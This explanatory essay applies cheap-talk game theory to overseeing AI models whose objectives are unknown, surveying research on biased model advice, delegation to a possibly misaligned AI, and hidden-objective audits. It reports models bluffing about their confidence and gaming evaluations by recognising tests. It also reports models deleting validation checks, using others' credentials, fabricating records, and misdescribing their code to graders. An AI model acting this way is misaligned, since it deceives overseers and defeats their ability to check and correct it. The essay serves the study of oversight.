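| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0061 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0132 | 0.0352 |

The fourth column assumes that every report is exactly x + b and that the receiver chooses 1 if the report is above 1. Under these assumptions, even a credulous receiver would do much better with these models than a sophisticated one does with a strategic sender. People overcommunicate too, but at a bias of 0.12 the models conveyed about four and a half times as much information as a sender would in equilibrium.

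A receiver can remove the offset only if she knows its size. A report of 0.62 might come from a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12, or from a state of 0.58 and a bias of 0.04. In the study, the receiver was a statistical program that the researchers fitted to pairs of states and messages, separately for each model, bias and type of prompt. The fitting in effect gave the program the bias, and the program subtracted the offset. The researchers also told the models their bias, so the study tests the case where both sides know it.

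Suppose instead that she knew only that the five biases in the study were equally likely. She would subtract their average, 0.05, from the report, and her loss would be their variance, about 0.002, still far below the 0.0156 she would lose on average in equilibrium if she knew each bias. Not knowing the bias would add little to her loss here because all the biases are small and the models report so simply. The variance would grow quickly with a wider range of biases.

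A constant offset is also easy to learn. The receiver can find it by comparing one report with the true state. If she never sees the true state, she can still estimate the offset from the average report, provided she knows the average state. If the states average 0.50 and the reports 0.62, the offset is about 0.12, and 200 reports are enough to measure it to within about 0.02. This works only if the sender does not react to being corrected.

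The models had no reason to react, which limits what the result shows about their honesty. Because the statistical receiver learned from each model's actual way of reporting, it would also have corrected for any other consistent rule. The model was therefore like a sender who can commit to a way of reporting, who does best by revealing everything. A receiver who always subtracted 0.12 would have given the models a reason to exaggerate further. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them, and they propose testing this next.

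When the researchers told the eight models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, the four reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) stated one of its exact intervals in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages. The other four almost never did. Following the hint increased the model's own loss in 29 of 32 comparisons, as expected with this receiver. The formula for these intervals is standard and may well be in the training data, so the models may have recalled it rather than worked it out.

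Senders trained by playing the game may behave differently from the language models. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite Condorelli and Furlan (2024), who simulated agents that learned the same game by reinforcement learning and found that the agents tended to convey less information as the bias grew. Those agents adapted to the receiver's actions, whereas the language models only read a description of the game.

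### When people listen to a biased model

People who use a language model often do not know whether its operator has told it to favour one side. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compares two warnings, one that leaves the model's bias uncertain and one that reveals it. The general warning says that models make honest mistakes but may also have other motives, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The specific warning also tells the reader whether the model has instructions to make her agree or disagree on the question at hand.

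The general warning is less informative because, if the model is equally likely to push either way, the reader can't tell whether to move her opinion up or down after hearing its arguments. She can only give them less weight, and then she also gives less weight to a model that nobody has told to persuade her. The specific warning lets her discount the arguments on one side and still learn from any concession to the other. However, it doesn't specify how far the model will exaggerate, and the coin-jar experiment suggests that people who know the direction of a bias can still underestimate its size. The paper's title indicates that a light intervention can offer some protection.

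### Language models as receivers

In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), five language models played against each other as senders and receivers in games about job applications, medical insurance claims and used cars. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts. The receiver could check half of them, only a few at a time, and checking lowered its payoff. Stating a fact lowered the sender's payoff, and the sender was penalized if a check exposed a false claim. Both sides knew what the other wanted, so this study also tests a known bias. Each pair of models played 90 games with 12 facts and 90 with 24.

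The table shows the receivers' results in the games with 12 facts. The last two columns, both weighted by importance, give the share of facts on which the receiver rejected the sender's claim and the share on which it rejected a true claim.

| Receiver | Accuracy | Spent on checks | Payoff | Claims rejected | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
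| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The models do not simply trust a sender who has a stake in the outcome, since they rejected claims on about half of the facts. But about four in ten of the claims that GPT-5-mini rejected were true. GPT-4.1-mini rejected true claims least often and spent by far the most on checks. Mahmud and colleagues say it performed extremely poorly, but it judged the facts about as accurately as the others. The payoff is roughly accuracy minus spending, so nearly all of the difference in the receivers' payoffs comes from what they spent. A model that cannot tell which claims to doubt can compensate by checking them, if checking is cheap.

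The researchers then removed the checks and the cost of making claims for one pair, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, which made the game cheap talk with a known conflict of interest. The sender invented and exaggerated much more. The receiver became more suspicious, including of true claims, and judged the facts less accurately than when it could check some of them. It judged them best when it could see whether anything the sender disclosed was true. Because no equilibrium is available for a game in free-form language, the experiment can't show how much of the lost accuracy was unavoidable and how much came from discounting the sender's claims poorly. With only one pair of models, it also can't show how other receivers would cope.

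A receiver may also recognise a reason for doubt without acting on it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how six models handle fabricated statistics, in more than a million trials across three professional fields. The models reliably detected a fabricated figure when they saw it alone, but treated it as valid when they had to combine several sources that disagreed. In those cases they sometimes endorsed the source even after noting the fabrication in their reasoning. The experiment concerns the quality of a source's evidence, not its interests, so it does not show that models ignore conflicts of interest. But the error resembles that of the estimators who read a disclosure and still discounted the advice too little. Asking a model whether it distrusts a source may not show how much weight it will give that source in its answer.

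## What follows when overseers cannot know a trained model's objective?

In the experiments with language models as advisers, the researchers wrote the model's bias into the prompt, but nobody writes down the true objective of a model that a company trains and releases. Developers adjust the model until its answers score well in training, and it may pursue something a little different from what they intended. An engineer who asks it whether a code change is safe to release is then a receiver who does not know the sender's bias.

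In that example the state is how safe the change is, the message is the model's report, and the action is how far the engineer relies on the change without checking it further. The bias is the gap between how much reliance the model's objective favours and how much is best for the engineer. A model "wants" something here only in the sense that its behaviour tends to bring it about. Economists proved the cheap-talk results for idealised players, so any application of them to trained models is an inference. The calculations are original unless a source is named.

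### Where the comparison strains

An investor who doubts an analyst can find out how many analysts work for investment banks, but no overseer has a collection of trained models whose true objectives she knows. Each training run may also produce an objective that no earlier model had. One expert may put the chance of misalignment at 1 per cent and another at 30 per cent, with no data to show which is wrong. The common prior that most of the earlier results need is therefore missing. In the threshold example, a receiver with badly wrong odds did worse than if she had ignored every sender.

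The model may also not know its own objective. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats an AI system's defection as a disposition that comes from its data and training, rather than as an intention. A receiver can still interpret such a sender, because she needs only the rule that links states to reports. But cheap-talk theory also predicts how a sender reacts when she corrects for his bias, and a disposition may not react at all. She can subtract a habitual overstatement, but a model that anticipates the correction will overstate by more, and she usually can't tell which kind of model she has.

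Another difficulty is that much of what an overseer knows about a model comes from the model's own output, such as its answers, written reasoning and behaviour in tests. An investor, by contrast, can look up an analyst's employer without asking the analyst. If the model's objective shapes its output, that objective influences both the advice and the overseer's evidence about the adviser.

### "This is safe"

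Suppose one code change in ten is dangerous and the model can tell which. An aligned model reports the truth, while a misaligned one calls every change safe. If the engineer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is misaligned, a report of "safe" lowers her estimate of the probability of danger from 10 per cent to 0.55 per cent, which is low enough for many decisions.

When mistakes are very harmful, a model's report that a change is safe can be too weak to act on. Suppose an overseer will release a change only if the chance of danger is below 0.1 per cent. The report can bring her estimate that low only if she puts the chance of misalignment below 0.9 per cent. Above that, a report of "safe" never changes her decision, however capable the model is. Doubt about the objective therefore weakens reports most when a misaligned model would also make them, especially if the overseer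 needs near certainty to act.

The overseer can believe the report "dangerous", because in the example only an aligned model sends it. She can also believe other admissions against the model's presumed interest, such as "I did not finish the task" or "I used a shortcut". But these reports are credible only if she is right about the direction of a misaligned model's bias. A model whose objective favoured delay or rejecting good work would raise false alarms, so she would have to doubt both reports.

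Asking a model what it wants does not remove overseers' doubt about its objective. Its answer is itself cheap talk, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that senders with different biases will not all report them honestly if the receiver then uses their advice. A model that doesn't know its own objective might sincerely give a false answer, which is no more useful to the overseer than a dishonest one.

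An overseer may also learn little from a clean record. In the two-round example, an enemy told the truth in the first round if the stake in the second was high enough. If the tests before release matter little to the model's objective and its later work matters a great deal, an aligned model and a patient misaligned one will produce the same record.

### Delegating to an AI that may be an enemy

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, avoid the need for a full list of possible objectives by assuming that the AI either shares the designer's aims entirely or wants the exact opposite. The designer decides which patients get a risky treatment. She gains 1 for each treated patient who needs it, loses 1 for each treated patient who does not, and gets 0 for the rest. She knows what share of patients need the treatment, but not how their other attributes relate to need. She chooses which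 of those attributes to show the AI, which knows the relationship and reports it to her. A misaligned AI can lie, but its report has to agree with the share she already knows, or she would catch the lie.

In their leading example, 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and an attribute splits the population into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. In the best case, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment, and an aligned AI reports this. A misaligned AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the lie fits the overseer's data. She then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it.

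She can limit the damage by showing the AI an attribute that singles out fewer patients. To get the larger group treated, the AI has to claim that at least half of it needs treatment. If the smaller group is below 20 per cent of patients, the larger one is above 80 per cent, and half of that is more than the 40 per cent of patients she knows need treatment. The AI can then influence only the treatment of the smaller group. The last column of the table follows from the payoffs if she maximises her expected payoff.

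| What the AI sees | Payoff if it is aligned | Payoff if it is misaligned | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute that splits patients 40/60 | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| An attribute that singles out just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

Fudenberg and Liang call these the trust, hedge and distrust points. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, or more than two thirds, there is no separate hedge point. Each extra patient whom the AI can influence then adds as much to the best case as it takes from the worst, so she should trust the AI fully if the chance of misalignment is below one half and give it no influence if the chance is above. With several groups of patients, she should hedge first in the group where the share needing treatment is furthest from half. By their formula, she should start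 hedging in a group where 65 per cent need treatment once the chance of misalignment passes 12.5 per cent. Where 52 per cent need it, she should wait until the chance reaches 48 per cent, because hedging there leaves the AI almost nothing to do.

She can do better if she knows something about how informative the attributes could be. Suppose 30 per cent of patients need treatment, and she can find an attribute that might prove that a patient needs treatment but could never rule it out. Fudenberg and Liang show that such attributes are best for intermediate levels of doubt. At even odds of misalignment, she would pick one that singles out about 16 per cent of patients, knowing that at least 16 per cent of any group need treatment. She then gains 0.163 from an aligned AI and loses 0.110 from a misaligned one, an average gain of 0.027, where before she could get only zero. She uses the AI as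 long as the chance of misalignment is below 71 per cent.

These thresholds favor the AI because both extremes assume that the attribute predicts need perfectly. If the 40/60 attribute has nothing to do with need, an aligned AI adds nothing, while a misaligned one can still tell the same lie and have the larger group treated, which leaves her 0.12 worse off. Any doubt about the AI's alignment is then a reason to withhold the attribute. On the other hand, a moderately biased AI would do less harm than one whose goals are exactly opposed to hers. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated interaction for later work.

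An overseer can cap the share of decisions that an AI's unverified claims can change, and to do so she needs to know only one probability about its objective. The cap works only because she has reliable figures of her own that the AI must match.

### When honesty and ability are both hidden

A model may fail because of its objective or because it lacks ability, and an overseer who sees a failure has to guess which. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this problem. In each round, a user either does a task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pays an AI agent a smaller fee to try it. The agent has high or low ability and is either honest or strategic. It sees whether its chance of success on the task is high or low, and reports one or the other. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic one maximises the fees it collects, which it receives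 whether or not it succeeds. The user learns how the task went only if she delegates it.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by every agent is never an equilibrium in the two-round game. If the overseer believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic agent would then lose nothing by overclaiming, so it would overclaim.

A simplified version, in which the overseer already knows the agent's ability, shows how trust encourages bluffing. Half of all tasks are easy. The agent succeeds on 90 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, and the overseer delegates when she thinks the chance of success is above 60 per cent. If strategic agents claim high confidence on every task, she still delegates after such a claim as long as she thinks more than a quarter of agents are honest.

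If she starts by thinking that half of them are honest, one failure after a confident claim lowers her probability of honesty from 0.5 to 0.1, and she stops delegating. If she starts at 0.8, a failure lowers it only to 0.31, so she keeps delegating, and a strategic agent can bluff on every hard task. The table gives the equilibrium bluffing rate in the first round for an agent that values the next fee at least 1.25 times as much as the current one.

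| Her initial probability that the agent is honest | Share of hard tasks on which a strategic agent claims high confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 44% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 100% |

Arghal and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in the full game, where bluffing also rises with the overseer's trust in the agent's ability. Within this range, making the agent more patient does not reduce its bluffing and changes only how often the overseer forgives a failure.

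An agent's report of low confidence is credible as long as the overseer delegates only after confident reports, since a strategic agent then gains nothing by understating its chances. But if she thinks most agents are strategic, there are equilibria in which she treats low confidence as the better sign. Strategic agents then report low confidence on some easy tasks, so such reports are no longer credible.

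The researchers then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success, so that any false report came from the incentives and not from poor self-knowledge. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight on future rounds across 100 combinations. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail and 98 per cent of those it would probably complete. Where the theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72 per cent. It seems to have bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated how likely the user was to accept a confident report. In cases where she was certain to accept, it put the chance at 68 per cent on average.

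On real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own accuracy, the game made its reports worse. It overstated its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 inside it. When it reported at least 90 per cent confidence, it was right 87 per cent of the time outside the game and 74 per cent inside it.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that, with this way of reporting, a user who takes reports at face value loses 68 per cent of what she could gain from delegating to an honest agent. A sophisticated user recovers less than a third of that loss and still loses about 48 per cent, because the reports no longer contain the information she would need to recover the rest. If every agent is strategic, the user who takes reports at face value does worse than she would with no agent unless at least 64 per cent of agents are able. Above 73 per cent, she does better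 than a sophisticated user who has the wrong odds, because that user turns away agents worth hiring.

The prompt gave the model its payoffs, so the experiment cannot show which objective a model acquires from training by default. It does show that a model can respond to an incentive to overclaim even when it has accurate information about its own chances.

### Two neighbouring results

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (October 2026) study an AI that wants to help a defender and not an attacker. Both trust the AI, and the uncertainty is about which of them is asking, not about the AI's alignment. Mattsson and colleagues prove that public advice cannot always let the defender work out her best strategy without also letting an equally capable attacker work out his. Their discussion of longer exchanges reverses the overseer's problem, because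 an attacker might behave well for several rounds to get valuable advice later, much as Sobel's enemy does.

Even knowing the objective would not guarantee good advice. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an AI that wants a person to answer "yes" to as many yes-or-no questions as possible. She knows this, and the AI commits beforehand to a rule for what it will report. When the AI picks the rule that suits it best, she gets at most 1.5 times as many answers right as she would with no advice.

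She gains nothing if the questions are unrelated. Suppose the answer to each is "yes" 30 per cent of the time. The AI recommends "yes" whenever that is the true answer, and in enough other cases that a "yes" recommendation is right only half the time. It therefore recommends "yes" 60 per cent of the time. If she follows its recommendations, she is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if she always answered "no".

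### Searching for a hidden objective

An overseer who can look inside a model need not rely on its statements about itself. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a model trained to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams were asked to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its internals and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only converse with it, did not.

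That result is encouraging about the value of access, but the teams were auditing a model that did have a hidden objective. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that auditors in a more recent game failed to identify the planted model. It also argues that if models can detect audits and hide their aims, auditors should not expect to catch one that is consistently misaligned. It suggests measuring how well models can evade audits before deciding how much weight to give a clean result.

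Suppose an overseer puts the chance of a hidden objective at 5 per cent. If an audit would detect such an objective 75 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 1.3 per cent, which is still too high for the engineer who needed less than 0.9 per cent. If the model hides the objective well enough that the audit would detect it only 10 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 4.5 per cent. The overseer cannot tell these two cases apart, because nobody can measure the detection rate on a real model.

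In December 2026 OpenAI described a method that gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search adversarially for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish tasks, deleted validation checks that blocked them, and fabricated records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* adds that the findings depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often these failures occur in real use. The audits reveal actions, and an action like deleting a check is compatible with many objectives, including finishing the user's task, even if the model pursues it clumsily.

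### Models that recognise tests

An overseer can also hide questions with known answers among the real ones. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 model by a different Chen and colleagues in which the overseer never reveals whether a task is real. If the AI has imperfect recall and she runs enough tests, she gets the best possible outcome, because misaligned types either fail a test or behave well to avoid detection. This result requires that the AI cannot tell tests from real tasks.

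An enemy benefits even if he recognises tests imperfectly. In the earlier example with nine tests and one real question, an enemy who could not tell them apart had a 10 per cent chance of lying on the real question before she caught him. If he recognises 80 per cent of tests, mistakes a real question for a test 10 per cent of the time, and lies on the first question that does not look like a test, his chance rises to 40 per cent.

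Researchers have found signs that many models recognize when they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier using a model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in all six models studied. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being tested and does not always mention it. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

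Anthropic's investigators used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states and found that, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect, so a reader can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results. The remaining 57 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts are better evidence, but only if the tools rarely miss the model's awareness of being tested.

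*EvalDetectBench* (2026), by British government researchers, points out that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions have no real consequences. There is now some evidence that both happen.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when one extra line told it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. Some of Fable 5.2's solutions also included false descriptions of the numbers in its own code, which at first made the graders that had caught it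 cheating look mistaken.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern in six OpenAI models. They compared a safety test of whether a model respects warnings with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Every model did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description lowered its score. Infobae also reports that when models worked out the test's purpose for themselves, they respected the warning in 61 per cent of attempts if they guessed correctly and in 23 per cent if they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test situations matched the real ones only approximately.

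Other studies disagree about how much it matters that a model recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

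If recognising a test always improved a model's behaviour by the same amount, an overseer could subtract that amount, just as a receiver subtracts a known bias. But the error makes models look better in some studies and worse in others, and these results suggest that it depends on what the model takes the test to be about. The six OpenAI models looked worse in the test than they were in use, so poor test results are ambiguous too.

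### Is there a bias to find?

Some of this may be too pessimistic about present models. Developers train them to be honest, and if the training works, it acts like the cost of lying in Kartik's model and would help even an overseer who never learns the bias. Suppose senders' biases β vary around an average of β̄, and each sender also loses r(m − x)² when it reports m in state x. On a very long scale, a sophisticated receiver's error is (β − β̄)/(1 + r). If the sender cares equally about not lying and getting its preferred action (r = 1), her error is half as large as with the credulous audience considered earlier, and her loss is a quarter as large.

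This assumes that every possible model has the same aversion to lying. But overseers worry about cases in which training went wrong, and training that failed to produce the intended objective may also have failed to produce honesty. Arghal and colleagues' model exaggerated once its payoffs rewarded exaggeration, which is a reason not to assume a large r.

Current models reveal more than a strategic sender would, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues found, and the model in the confidence game bluffed less than the theory predicts. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) offers some theoretical support for this. There, a sender that learns by reinforcement can reach higher payoffs than the best cheap-talk equilibrium allows, even when its preferences differ from the receiver's. An overseer could reasonably trust today's models more than the equilibrium suggests, but she should not expect the margin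 to last. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did not test their models against a receiver who adapted to them, and peralice's result suggests that a new version can acquire a sensitivity that its predecessor lacked.

The most basic objection is that a trained model may have no stable objective to call a bias. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues on ten language models. Each model faced everyday dilemmas under a rule that required it to set aside a value such as sympathy, along with a cue suggesting either that its answers were monitored or that they were not. Models followed the rule more often when the cue suggested monitoring, by 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. About a quarter of the variation in these gaps came from the pairing of model and value. The researchers worded the rule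 differently for each value, so some of that quarter may reflect the wording.

If a model's bias changes from question to question, much of the single-exchange theory still applies, because each report is like one from a new sender whose bias is drawn from the distribution of the model's biases across questions. If the receiver knows that distribution, it makes no difference to her whether she is unsure which model she has or which of its dispositions the question has triggered.

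The overseer's ability to learn from experience suffers much more. Even if no model is planning anything, she can infer little from a hundred honest reports on routine code about how a model will answer a question that brings out a different disposition. But concealment becomes less likely, because an enemy can wait for high stakes only if it pursues the same aim from one round to the next.

### What outside checks change

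The engineer can learn about the code by testing it, whatever the model's objective is. In her example, suppose an independent check catches nine in ten of the dangerous changes that the model calls safe. Even without a successful audit of the model's aims, she can then accept a chance of misalignment of up to 9 per cent, instead of 0.9 per cent, and still keep the danger below 0.1 per cent.

The figure holds only if the check's misses are independent of the model. A misaligned model that wrote the check, or has learned which faults the check overlooks, can choose those faults, and the check adds little. As with hidden tests, checks that the model cannot predict are more useful than predictable ones with the same average detection rate.

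Checking also costs money, which is why people consult a model at all. An overseer with a limited budget should check the reports that a misaligned model would also send. In the code example these are the "safe" reports, which make up more than 90 per cent of the total, so she will have to choose among them by how much harm a mistake would do.

Independent organisations now check models as well as individual reports. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports how often models exploited flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task, as measured by Gray Swan, a security startup that funds its own public assessments. The rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A high rate is strong evidence of a problem, because a model has little reason to look worse than it is. A low rate is weaker evidence that there is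 no problem, because the model may have recognised the scenarios as tests and behaved better than it otherwise would.
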